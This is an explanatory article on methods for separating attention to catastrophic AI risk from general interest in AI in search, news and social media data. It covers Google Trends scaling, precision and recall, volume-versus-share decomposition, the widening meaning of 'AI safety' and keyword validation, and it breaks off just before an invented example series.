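# Separating attention to catastrophic AI risk from general interest in AI in search, news and social media data

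## What is measured, and with which data

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of human control, whether through an accident, misuse or an AI system's own actions. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups want to know how much attention the public and the press give to this risk, and whether the amount is rising. They usually count searches for a phrase, newspaper articles that contain it or posts that mention it. These are trace data, which people and institutions leave in the course of other activity.

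Counts of searches, articles and posts about catastrophic AI risk are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, interest in AI of every kind has grown greatly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a rise in articles about extinction may reflect little more than a rise in articles about AI. Second, "AI safety" and "AI risk" can refer to human extinction, but also to content moderation, biased software or a faulty product, so a count of either phrase mixes these subjects in proportions that may change from year to year.

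### Attention and concern

Paying attention to a danger is different from worrying about it or believing in it. *The importance of salience* (Bromley-Trujillo and Poe, 2018), a study of climate policy in the American states, separates two things that political scientists often treat as one. It uses opinion surveys to measure whether people see an issue as a problem, and Google searches to measure attention, meaning an active effort to find out about the issue. Either can occur without the other, since many people tell pollsters they are concerned about something they have never read about, and many read about a subject out of curiosity.

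Surveys measure concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and 2026, concern that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but hardly changed among conservatives (45%, then 44%). A search index could not have shown that split directly, because it doesn't record searchers' politics or mood.

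*What We Read, What We Search* (2018), which compares news and searches across 193 countries, points out that researchers can also collect search records cheaply and without disturbing anyone, while polls take time and money to scale up. How well searches match poll results depends on the issue. *Internet search data and issue salience* (Mellon, 2014) tested weekly Google data against the polling firm Gallup's question about the country's "most important problem". The searches worked as a measure of how important people considered fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but worked less well for other issues.

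The evidence for AI is thin. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines US search data for 20 AI-related terms into a single index. The index is the component that the 20 series have most in common, and it accounts for 58.8% of their variation. It has a correlation of 0.57 with the proportion of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, but that correlation is based on only three points in time. Two unrelated series of three points would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

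### The kinds of trace data

**Search indices** show how the popularity of a search term varies over time and between places. The best known is Google Trends, which is free and goes back to 2004. It gives a number for each term and period, and only Google can see the individual searches. Users can enter exact keywords or choose a "topic", which is a group of related words, misspellings and translations. Google compiles these groups and doesn't publish how.

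**News archives** contain the articles themselves, so researchers can read them as well as count them. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) used ProQuest to count articles with AI as a main subject in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. Three trained students then labelled 208 articles from the year to June 2022 on 40 variables. The counts showed how AI coverage rose and fell, but the articles had to be read to find that at most a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

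A count of news stories depends on what editors and reporters choose to cover. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe argue that it reflects media and political elites more than the public at large, because novelty and conflict make a story newsworthy whether or not readers care about the issue. News and search data are also not independent. *What We Read, What We Search* cites work on Ebola in the United States that found news coverage to be a significant driver of searches.

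**Social media posts** also contain text, and ordinary users write many of them. But a platform's users are not a representative sample of the population, and a few prolific accounts can write a large share of the posts.

**Page views** are counts of how often readers open a given page, and Wikipedia publishes them for its articles. A view of an article on existential risk from AI is less ambiguous than a search for "AI risk", but it includes no text written by the reader.

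The methods an analyst can use depend on whether the data include text. A person or a program can read each article or post and judge whether it concerns extinction or a chatbot that gave bad tax advice. Search indices and page views are only numbers, so the analyst can pick a better term or page, divide by another number, or use a statistical model to adjust for general interest in AI. Google Trends also lists related queries, the terms that people enter along with the one in question. These give some hint of what people were looking for, but they cannot be used to classify individual searches.

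### The Google Trends index

Google Trends reports no numbers of searches. Google explains the calculation on its help page: it divides the searches for a term by all searches made in the same place and period, then scales the results from 0 to 100. For a single term over time, the peak gets 100:

index in week t = 100 × (n / N in week t) ÷ (highest n / N in the period requested)

Here n is the number of searches for the term and N the number of searches on all subjects. Moon and Barlev, in *Google Search Data for Psychological Scientists*, call the scores "proportions of proportions". Suppose 20 of every million searches in one week contain "AI extinction", and the year's highest weekly figure is 80 per million. The first week scores 25 and the peak week scores 100.

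The index is therefore already a share, but of all searches rather than of searches about AI. Dividing by that total corrects for growth in Google use but not for growth in interest in AI. The index can also fall while the number of searches for a term rises, as *Google Trends*, a Google News Initiative lesson for journalists, explains.

The data are also less reliable for rare terms. Google shows 0 when too few people searched for a term to pass a privacy threshold, so a zero is a missing value and does not mean that nobody searched. Google also adds random noise, which is most visible where searches are few. Scores are whole numbers, and one very large spike can reduce every other week to "<1". Moon and Barlev requested the same series on six different days, each of which draws on a fresh sample of searches. Agreement between the versions, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.95 for series without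 zeros, 0.73 for those with up to 10% zeros, and 0.06 for those with more than half zeros, which makes the last group useless. Daily data for a phrase as specialized as "AI existential risk" in a single US state will probably fall into that group.

Google (2025) has begun testing an API that uses the same scale for every request, so researchers can combine series they downloaded separately. It still gives no absolute numbers, and it covers only the most recent 1,800 days. If that limit stays, the API will no longer include data from before ChatGPT's release by the end of 2027.

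### Volume, share and three kinds of accuracy

Attention to catastrophic AI risk can be measured as a volume or as a share. The volume is the number of items about the risk, and the share is that number divided by a stated total, the denominator. If 100 articles about AI appear in one month and 10 of them are about catastrophic risk, the volume is 10 and the share of all AI articles is 10%. If the next month brings 200 AI articles, 20 of them about catastrophic risk, the volume has doubled but the share is unchanged. Readers came across twice as many articles about the risk, even though the press devoted the same part of its AI coverage to it.

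In practice nobody starts out knowing which 10 articles are the right ones. The analyst searches for a phrase, or runs a classifier (a program that assigns each text to a category), and gets a selection with mistakes in it. Say the method picks out 16 of the 100:

| | About catastrophic AI risk | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Not selected | 2 | 82 | 84 |
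| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

- Precision is the fraction of selected items that truly belong to the category: 8 of 16, or 50%.
- Recall is the fraction of items truly in the category that the method selects: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the fraction of items outside the category that the method wrongly selects: 8 of 90, or about 9%.

With a false positive rate of 9%, half of the selected articles are wrong. Catastrophe is a small part of AI coverage, so even a modest error rate on the rest yields as many wrong articles as right ones. The measured share is then 16% when the true share is 10%. To calculate any of these figures, the analyst needs a hand-coded sample, a set of texts that trained people have labelled, to compare against.

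Even a simple search can have low precision. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) collected 300 tweets over three weeks with the search terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence", and one researcher labelled them all. Only 172 were about artificial intelligence, a precision of 57%. The term "AI" also matched tweets about the basketball player Allen Iverson. Eight tweets concerned existential risk. Recall is unknown because the study examined only the tweets that the search returned, not the relevant ones it missed.

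### Why "general AI attention" and not "hype"

People often call the surge of interest in AI "hype", but scholars use the word in different senses, so "separating risk from hype" would be an ambiguous description of the task. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This definition depends on the support for each claim, not on the volume of coverage. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) gives the more usual definition, a wave of rising expectations about a new technology, often followed by disappointment.

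Vicsek and colleagues define a hype phase by both exaggerated language and rising coverage, and their results show that one can occur without the other. In the year before ChatGPT, most articles in the three newspapers used no hype rhetoric, and disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises. The volume of coverage was inconclusive, since it was lower than in 2019 but much higher than in the early 2010s. They concluded that AI was not in a hype phase in those newspapers.

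Researchers disagree about whether journalists hyped AI. Nielsen's review of research on the press, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concludes that industry sources tend to lead the reporting. In a 2018 study of British outlets, nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. João Magalhães and Rik Smit prefer the term "mediated technological drama" to "hype". According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they examined AI coverage in an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023 and found stories that presented AI's arrival as inevitable but its course as uncertain, with companies, governments and experts fighting over it. Some critics of the industry distrust the word "hype" for a different reason. Liberal Currents' *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that AI's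 problems would remain if all the hype disappeared.

The worst difficulty for measurement is that some writers count warnings of catastrophe as hype. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) lists talk of an apocalypse among the components of chatbot hype, and *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) treats extinction warnings as advertising for the technology's power. Both may be right about the motives of some speakers, but an analyst who subtracted hype in this sense would remove the attention to catastrophic risk they were trying to measure. The term "general AI attention" avoids this problem. It means the total volume of searches, articles or posts about AI of any kind, exaggerated or not, so an analyst can count it without first deciding who is exaggerating.

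### Who needs the distinction

Campaigners need to separate attention to catastrophic AI risk from general interest in AI to judge their own effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. To check this against search or news data, a group has to know whether a jump in mentions came from its campaign or from a new chatbot released the same week. Public opinion researchers have the same problem over longer periods when they check whether searches and poll results move together.

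The distinction also matters to critics who hold that talk of extinction crowds out attention to the harms AI does now. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes that case for job losses, bias and concentrated computing power. The evidence on individual readers goes against this view. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained more worried about present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that this leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and the agendas of institutions. For newspapers, the critics' claim is about shares of coverage, which a count of articles can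 test if it separates catastrophic risk from present harms.

Critics argue, in part, that talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT set off the interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. If so, articles about AI and articles about extinction would increase together even if neither influenced the other.

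## How the growth of interest in AI lifts every AI-related count

Since the share is the volume divided by the number of AI articles, the volume is the product of two factors:

volume = general AI attention × share

When the share of AI articles that discuss extinction is constant, the number of those articles grows at the same rate as AI coverage overall. This also applies to articles about chatbots, computer chips and any other AI subject with a steady share.

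Call the volume V, general AI attention A and the share s, and mark the earlier period 0 and the later one 1. The growth factors multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

V₁/V₀ = (A₁/A₀) × (s₁/s₀)

ln(V₁/V₀) = ln(A₁/A₀) + ln(s₁/s₀)

The first term on the right is the growth from general AI attention, and the second is the growth from a change in the share. Dividing either term by the total growth gives the fraction of growth it accounts for.

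Growth is harder to split between the two factors in plain counts than in logarithms. Suppose AI articles double from 100 to 200 and the share about catastrophic risk doubles from 10% to 20%, so the number of risk articles rises from 10 to 40. More AI coverage alone would have added 10 articles, and so would a larger share alone. The other 10 come from the two increases combined, and there is no good reason to credit them to either one. In logarithms, each factor accounts for exactly half of the growth. If the share falls while the number of risk articles rises, the share's contribution is negative and general AI attention accounts for more than 100% of the growth.

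### The six months before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied news published between May 31, 2022 and May 31, 2023, with ChatGPT's launch in the middle. To capture the coverage most people see, they chose 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, among them the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. After removing duplicates and pages that did not discuss AI, they had 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences about AI.

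They labelled these sentences with semantic frames. A frame is a type of situation with roles for the people and things in it. In a headline that asks why artists are warning against AI-generated images, the word "warning" evokes the frame *Warning*, the artists fill the role of speaker, and the use of the images is the topic. A program called LOME automatically assigned 420,155 frames, using definitions from FrameNet, a database of English words and the situations they evoke. The researchers then picked out by hand 19 frames that were connected with danger and occurred at least 100 times. These include *Warning*, *Risky_situation* and *Catastrophe*, but also *Theft*, *Weapon* and *Arrest*.

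With their figures the split looks like this:

| | Before launch | After launch | Growth factor | Logarithm | Part of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 | 1.853 | 91% |
| Share with a danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 | 0.173 | 9% |
| Articles with such a frame per month | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6 | 2.026 | 100% |

The number of AI articles with danger-related language rose 7.6-fold, and about nine tenths of that growth came from the growth of AI coverage as a whole. (The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages in its text work out at 6.4.)

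The figure of 6.4 is uncertain. The researchers found their articles through Google searches, and they note signs that Google gives more weight to recent pages, which would lead to an undercount of articles from the months before the launch. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the data date from those months. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure, because general AI attention would still account for 86% of the growth if AI coverage had only tripled.

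The rise in the share is harder to interpret, partly because the mix of outlets changed. Coverage on the five Indian sites was minimal before the launch and then grew about tenfold. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East and found a cautionary bias in the North American ones. If Indian outlets were also less cautionary in 2023, their added coverage lowered the overall danger share, and the share rose more within each outlet than it did overall.

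However, some of the seven-point rise probably reflects longer treatment of AI, not a darker view of it. An article needs only one danger-related frame to count, and after the launch the average number of AI mentions per article rose from 8.8 to 11.8, while the program found about 19% more frames per article. If danger words were scattered through the text at random and at an unchanged rate, the extra text alone would have raised the share from 37.7% to about 43%. The actual effect was smaller because such words cluster in certain articles.

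Counting frames instead of articles avoids the problem of length. Ryazanov and colleagues found that danger-related frames went from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, so the language did shift toward danger. But the total number of frames rose 7.6-fold and the number of danger-related frames 9.5-fold, so general AI attention again accounts for about nine tenths of the growth.

### What the danger was

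A danger-related frame can appear in a sentence about software that detects tumours as easily as in one about software that takes over the world, so the frame alone does not show who or what is dangerous. To find out, two annotators, one trained in computer science and the other in social science, read 400 randomly chosen sentences with such a frame, 200 from each half of the year. One annotator judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. They chose the same broad category for 78.5% of the sentences from before the launch and 81.5% of those from after it.

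They also noted what kind of danger each sentence described. The table gives the number of sentences out of 200, with the first coder's count before the slash and the second coder's after it.

| AI as the source of danger | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Loss of jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
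| Specific reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
| Unspecified or broad danger | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Total | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to fraud and abuse, which ChatGPT made easier, and to a more general worry about AI. The counts support the second explanation better than the first. Unspecified threats roughly doubled and make up nearly half of the later total, while crime and cheating make up about an eighth. Together with jobs and specific cases, crime and cheating account for 30%, slightly more than the 26% that concern humanity's survival. The number of articles about AI and danger is therefore a poor measure of the number about catastrophe. Unspecified warnings are hard for any method to classify, because the speaker may have had extinction or fake essays in mind.

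Did attention to catastrophe grow faster than AI coverage in these months? The study contains three indications, and they disagree:

- Articles that mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person, went from 15 to 100. That was about 1.9% of AI articles in both periods.
- The *Catastrophe* frame went from 65 occurrences to 442, slightly less than the growth in frames overall.
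- Sentences about danger to humanity rose from about 11% of the hand-coded danger sentences to about 17%, while danger-related language was itself becoming more common.

The hand-coding is the most direct evidence because somebody read the sentences. Mentions of AGI include companies describing their mission, and *Catastrophe* is a general frame for disasters. But the hand-coded samples are small, so the increase from 23 to 33 sentences in the first coder's labels could easily be chance, and the increase from 21 to 35 in the second coder's is borderline. Taken at face value, the two sets of labels imply that sentences about existential danger became roughly 14 to 16 times as common, and the growth of AI coverage would still account for about three quarters of that increase.

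### AI coverage since 2023

AI coverage surged when ChatGPT launched, but it had also surged before and has surged again since. According to earlier research that Ryazanov and colleagues review, reporting on AI began to climb steeply between 2014 and 2016, and about 40% of all mentions of AI in one collection covering 1991 to 2018 came from the final year.

Growth continued after 2023. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream media articles on generative AI alone between January 2022 and July 2025, an average of about 6,800 a month. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for those with at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk. These articles rose from 0.31% of everything the newspaper published in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, climbing especially sharply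 after 2022.

Companies reacted later than newspapers. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of the annual reports it covers that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The largest increase came in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT, when the share rose from 9.8% to 30.4%. Partial data for 2026 suggest that the share is still rising.

Both of these percentages are shares of all articles or all reports, not of those about AI, so they still include the growth of general attention to AI. The number of annual reports that mention AI risk rose 23-fold, from 28 to 643. The collection of reports grew only about 1.6-fold, so the share that mention AI risk still rose 15-fold. But 1,023 of the 1,561 reports for 2025 mentioned AI in some way, and a large part of that 15-fold rise may only reflect that companies now write about AI.

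Attention to one AI product can level off while attention to AI as a whole keeps growing. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, a study of 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages, describes a burst of coverage driven by novelty that steadied within two years of the launch. Using articles about ChatGPT to measure general attention to AI would therefore understate how much that attention grew later.

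The best recent evidence on both volume and share comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly rich countries. Its monitor tracks news of harm that AI has caused or could plausibly cause. The data come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same incident into one event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD can therefore compare harmful AI events with all AI events.

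At a conference in January, OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their rate per AI event remained stable. The OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, and according to AIM their share of all AI news had fallen. If the share is stable, growth in general AI attention accounts for all of the growth in the incident count. If the share is falling, it accounts for more than all of it, because the falling share partly offsets the effect of growing attention.

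Few published figures come with a total for AI as a whole. TIME reported that the number of accounts of malicious actors using AI, mostly for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Without the number of AI stories in the same years, a reader cannot tell whether misuse makes up a larger share of AI news than before.

The OECD's series is a weak measure of attention to catastrophic risk in particular. Recent entries include job cuts at Qantas, AI glasses that students used to cheat in exams, and limits on data centres in Norway. The total can also stay steady while coverage of individual themes changes a lot. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some took up a growing share of coverage while others came and went or declined.

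### Why risk counts rise with interest in AI

Splitting a rise into volume and share shows how much of it coincided with the growth of AI coverage, but not what caused it. General interest in AI and counts of catastrophic AI risk can rise together through three processes, and only the first is clearly an artefact of measurement.

As more is written about AI, words such as "risk" or "threat" appear near it by chance more often. Shen's search picked up an article on Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and a *Wall Street Journal* article on Harvard's endowment in which the threats came from the government and AI was mentioned only for its "beneficial use". Shen read 360 of the selected articles, 20 for each of 18 topics, and found that only 165 (46%) had at least one full paragraph on harm from AI or a title that made such harm clear. The 360 articles were the most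 typical for each topic, not a random sample, so the figure for the whole collection could be higher or lower.

Mistakes of this kind increase with AI coverage even when attention to catastrophe does not. In the earlier example of 100 AI articles, the search selected 8 correct articles and 8 wrong ones. If AI coverage rises to 640 articles and none of the added articles are about catastrophe, the search still finds the 8 correct articles but now selects 56 wrong ones. The count quadruples from 16 to 64, although the number of articles about catastrophe is unchanged. Dividing by AI coverage only partly corrects this, because the measured share falls from 16% to 10% while the true share falls from 10% to 1.6%.

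Passing mentions are more common in some sources than in others. *The AI Risk Observatory* found that only 6.9% of the annual reports for 2025 mentioned AI solely in general or ambiguous terms. Vague language mostly appeared alongside more specific statements.

Growing interest in AI can create real attention to catastrophic risk by bringing in new audiences. Someone who had never thought about AI may try a chatbot, start reading about the technology and come across the argument that it could end humanity. A news site that hardly covered AI before ChatGPT may now report on both AI's uses and its dangers.

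Ryazanov and colleagues distinguish people who read only about AI, who experience changes in a theme's share of AI coverage, from people who read the news at random, who experience changes in its volume. After November 2022, the random readers became far more likely to meet almost any theme connected with AI. They matter more to a campaign group that wants to know how many people have heard of the risk, and removing the growth of AI coverage would hide most of the change in what they saw.

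News about catastrophic risk can also raise interest in AI in general. A prominent warning leads people to look up the technology, its makers and its products, and journalists write about these too. Suppose a month normally brings 100 AI articles, 10 of them about catastrophic risk. A well-known scientist then warns of extinction. The warning leads to 10 more articles about the risk and 30 about the scientist's company and its latest product, which do not mention the risk. The number of risk articles has doubled to 20, while the total number of AI articles has risen to 140. The formula attributes 49% of the growth in risk articles to general AI attention, although the warning caused all of it.

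Monthly totals cannot separate these processes, because both numbers rise in all three. Researchers can identify the passing mentions by reading the articles. To tell new audiences from the effects of risk news, they need to know the order of events, for example whether searches for AI rose in the hours after a warning or had already risen with a product launch the day before. A statistical model that only holds interest in AI constant does not distinguish between the processes, so it may remove real attention to risk along with the passing mentions.

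## What "AI safety" and "AI risk" refer to, and what a keyword search catches

A search for "AI safety" or "AI risk" often returns articles whose authors used the phrase deliberately but had a danger other than catastrophe in mind. The two phrases cover at least seven subjects:

- Extinction and loss of control. In May 2023 hundreds of executives and academics signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
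- Misuse for weapons. The same organization warned that drug-discovery software could help people build chemical weapons, according to *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of the British press.
- Bias and toxicity. Britain's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" of AI systems, as Fearnley and Habli (2025) report in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*.
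- Content moderation. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article for the news site Semafor, decisions about which ethnicities an image generator depicts are an example of what now counts as AI safety.
- Reliability of products. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, included crashes of self-driving cars among the harms that AI safety should cover.
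- Cybersecurity. The European Network for AI Safety mentions cyberwarfare in its explanation of the term.
- Business and investment risk. Companies list AI among the risks in their annual reports, as the AI Risk Observatory found.

Extinction and loss of control always count as catastrophic AI risk. Weapons and cyberattacks count only if they could kill very large numbers of people, and the remaining subjects do not count. A single article can cover several of these subjects. The discussion paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 covered misuse and loss of control as well as bias, fairness and disruption to jobs. Anyone labelling articles by hand needs a rule for such mixed cases.

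### How the meaning widened

Fearnley and Habli take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning over time. They can spread horizontally, to new kinds of harm, or vertically, to milder ones. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread horizontally to adults in offices and to behaviour online, and vertically to single or unintended acts.

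Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. They find that the term "AI safety" has expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically, to milder harms such as anxiety, low mood and dependence on chatbots.

In this account, extinction is a late addition. Albergotti describes the opposite order. For most of the previous decade, a small group of people used "AI safety" for largely theoretical catastrophic risks, while those who studied bias or surveillance considered their fields separate. The phrase came to cover nearly every drawback of software only after ChatGPT. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also judge the catastrophic meaning to be as old as the phrase. The two histories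 are compatible, because Fearnley and Habli trace the concept of safety and the others trace the phrase "AI safety". The history of the phrase matters more for counts, because a keyword search matches phrases.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes that second history. She told Semafor that AI safety had always included many issues, and that the British institute had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems, though the institute's own list of discrimination and biased outputs fits poorly with that description. If Albergotti is right, most early uses of "AI safety" concerned catastrophe and the proportion fell after 2022, whereas Nelson's account implies that the proportion was never high. Neither counted uses of the phrase, and Fearnley and Habli rely on selected quotations, which show that a meaning exists but not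 how common it is. Labelling how the phrase is used in a few hundred articles from each year would settle the question for newspapers.

Researchers also disagree about what "AI safety" should mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of the field. The broadest includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The second covers only or mainly catastrophic risks from future systems. The third includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. They find that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked but act on the catastrophic one. Wikipedia's entry opens with accidents and misuse in general, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

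Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad definition because it explains why philosophical work on whether machines would seek power belongs in the same field as technical work on detecting unusual inputs. They also argue that it makes funders and governments less likely to overlook useful research on bias or privacy. They reply to the objection that the definition would include everything by saying that work on the legitimacy of AI's power, or on AI's benefits, would still fall outside it. Their argument may be good for research policy, but as more people adopt the broad definition, counts of "AI safety" will become a worse measure of attention to catastrophic risk.

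Some people who worry about extinction want it named separately from problems such as bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects. He guessed that bias researchers were widening the term to undermine work against extinction, though the article offers no evidence of this. Others feared that the phrase would become partisan. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI described a worry that, if "AI safety" covered content moderation as well as bioweapons, it would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

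### Institutes that dropped the word

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, guessed in the same article that use of the word "safety" might be at its peak. Within 16 months, Britain and the US had both dropped the word from the names of their AI Safety Institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

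These changes affect counts because an organization's name can match a search term. Suppose a newspaper reports that the British institute tested whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. A search for "AI safety" would catch the article in January 2025, even if the phrase appeared only in the institute's name, but would miss an otherwise identical article in March that used the new name. The count would fall even though the press was paying the same attention to the danger. Adding "AI security" to the search would catch the March article, along with many about hackers and passwords. It is better to search for the institutes by their old and new names, and to count those articles separately from the ones that use "AI safety" as an ordinary phrase.

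The problem is worse in Chinese and German, which each have one everyday word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *Sicherheit*). A German article on *KI-Sicherheit* may be about extinction or about protecting a company's network. Translators into English have to choose between the two meanings, so the same Chinese document may count as "AI safety" in one translation and "AI security" in another. A Google Trends topic groups translations together, so it may also mix the two meanings.

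### Building and testing a search string

Most studies that select texts by keyword do not test the keywords. Stryker and colleagues (2006), in *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis*, proposed testing keywords by precision and recall. They reviewed content analyses from 2000 to 2005 and found that, of those based on electronic databases, fewer than 40% gave any information about their search terms and only 6% discussed whether the terms were valid.

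Völker, Hirschauer and colleagues (2025), in *Search term validation in agricultural economics*, carry out such a test on German articles about animal welfare in farming. The same steps would work for catastrophic AI risk:

1. Choose the archive and the period. They took eight German publications from 2010 to 2023.
2. Write a deliberately broad string, with terms from the research question, synonyms, earlier studies and a first look at the results. Theirs combined variants of "animal protection" with 15 terms for farming and returned 2,699 articles.
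3. Write down what makes an article relevant, and check that different people apply the rules alike. Three coders separately labelled a random sample of 100 articles. If they disagreed too often, the researchers revised the rules and repeated the exercise with a new sample.
4. Estimate precision and recall, adjust the string and test it again.

The measure of agreement in the third step is Krippendorff's alpha:

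α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance, and Völker and colleagues required at least 0.8. One of their rules excluded articles that mentioned the subject only in passing. A study of AI needs a similar rule, for example to decide whether one sentence about extinction in a long profile of a chatbot company is enough to include the article.

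Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because the analyst only has to read a random sample of the search results. If 50 of 100 sampled articles are relevant, precision is probably between 40% and 60%.

Recall takes more work to measure. The analyst has to sample from a broader pool, such as all articles that mention AI, label the sample, and check how many of the relevant articles the search string would have found. If catastrophe makes up 5% of AI coverage, a sample of 500 articles contains about 25 relevant ones. If the string finds 15 of those, estimated recall is 60%, but the true figure could easily be from about 40% to 80%. This check also misses relevant articles outside the pool, so the pool should be as broad as is practical.

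A common summary of the two figures is their harmonic mean, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It favours balance: 80% on both gives 0.80, while 70% and 90% give about 0.79.

Researchers usually think up the candidate terms themselves, and people are bad at this. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly political science students, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 posts containing "healthcare". The median participant listed eight. Together they listed 149 different words, 66% of which appeared on only one list, and no two lists were the same. Almost all the words were plainly relevant once someone had suggested them.

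The choice of keyword list changed the findings. In a parallel exercise on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, King and colleagues measured the average mood of the posts that each of the 43 lists selected. Some lists made the public reaction look extremely negative, while others made it look fairly positive because they picked up expressions of community spirit.

Their remedy is a program that proposes words and leaves the choice to a person. Applied to AI, it would work like this:

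1. The analyst collects articles that are almost certainly about the subject, such as those with "AI" and "human extinction", as a reference set. The other AI articles form the search set.
2. Several classifiers learn to tell the two sets apart from a sample of each, then process the whole search set. Some articles there look to at least one classifier as if they belonged in the reference set. These "mistakes" are valuable, since they probably discuss the same subject in other words.
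3. The program compares the words in the lookalike articles with those in the rest. A word in 5 of 10 lookalikes and 15 of 50 other articles becomes a candidate, because 50% is more than 30%. A statistical score then ranks the candidates by how well they separate the two groups.
4. The analyst picks the useful terms, adds them to the string and runs the program again.

A person still has to check the lists. In a test on the Boston tweets, a single automatic run suggested "prayforboston" and "fbi", but placed "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, among the words that point to other subjects.

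King and colleagues also warn of "conversational drift", when people change the words they use for a subject and a fixed search string misses them. Supporters of gay marriage began to call it "marriage equality", so a search for the older phrase would have missed more and more of one side of the debate. A count of "existential risk" could likewise miss campaigners against AI risk who switch to "superintelligence".

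### When precision changes over time

A string with mediocre precision can still show a trend correctly if its mistakes stay in proportion. Call the number of articles that the search returns H, the true number about catastrophic risk T, precision p and recall r. The number of correctly selected articles is both T × r and H × p, so

H = T × r ÷ p

and the growth from an earlier period (0) to a later one (1) is

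H₁/H₀ = (T₁/T₀) × (r₁/r₀) ÷ (p₁/p₀)

If precision and recall are constant, the count grows exactly as fast as the true number. If precision falls because the phrase acquires new meanings, the count rises with no change in attention to catastrophe. Here is an invented series for "AI safety":

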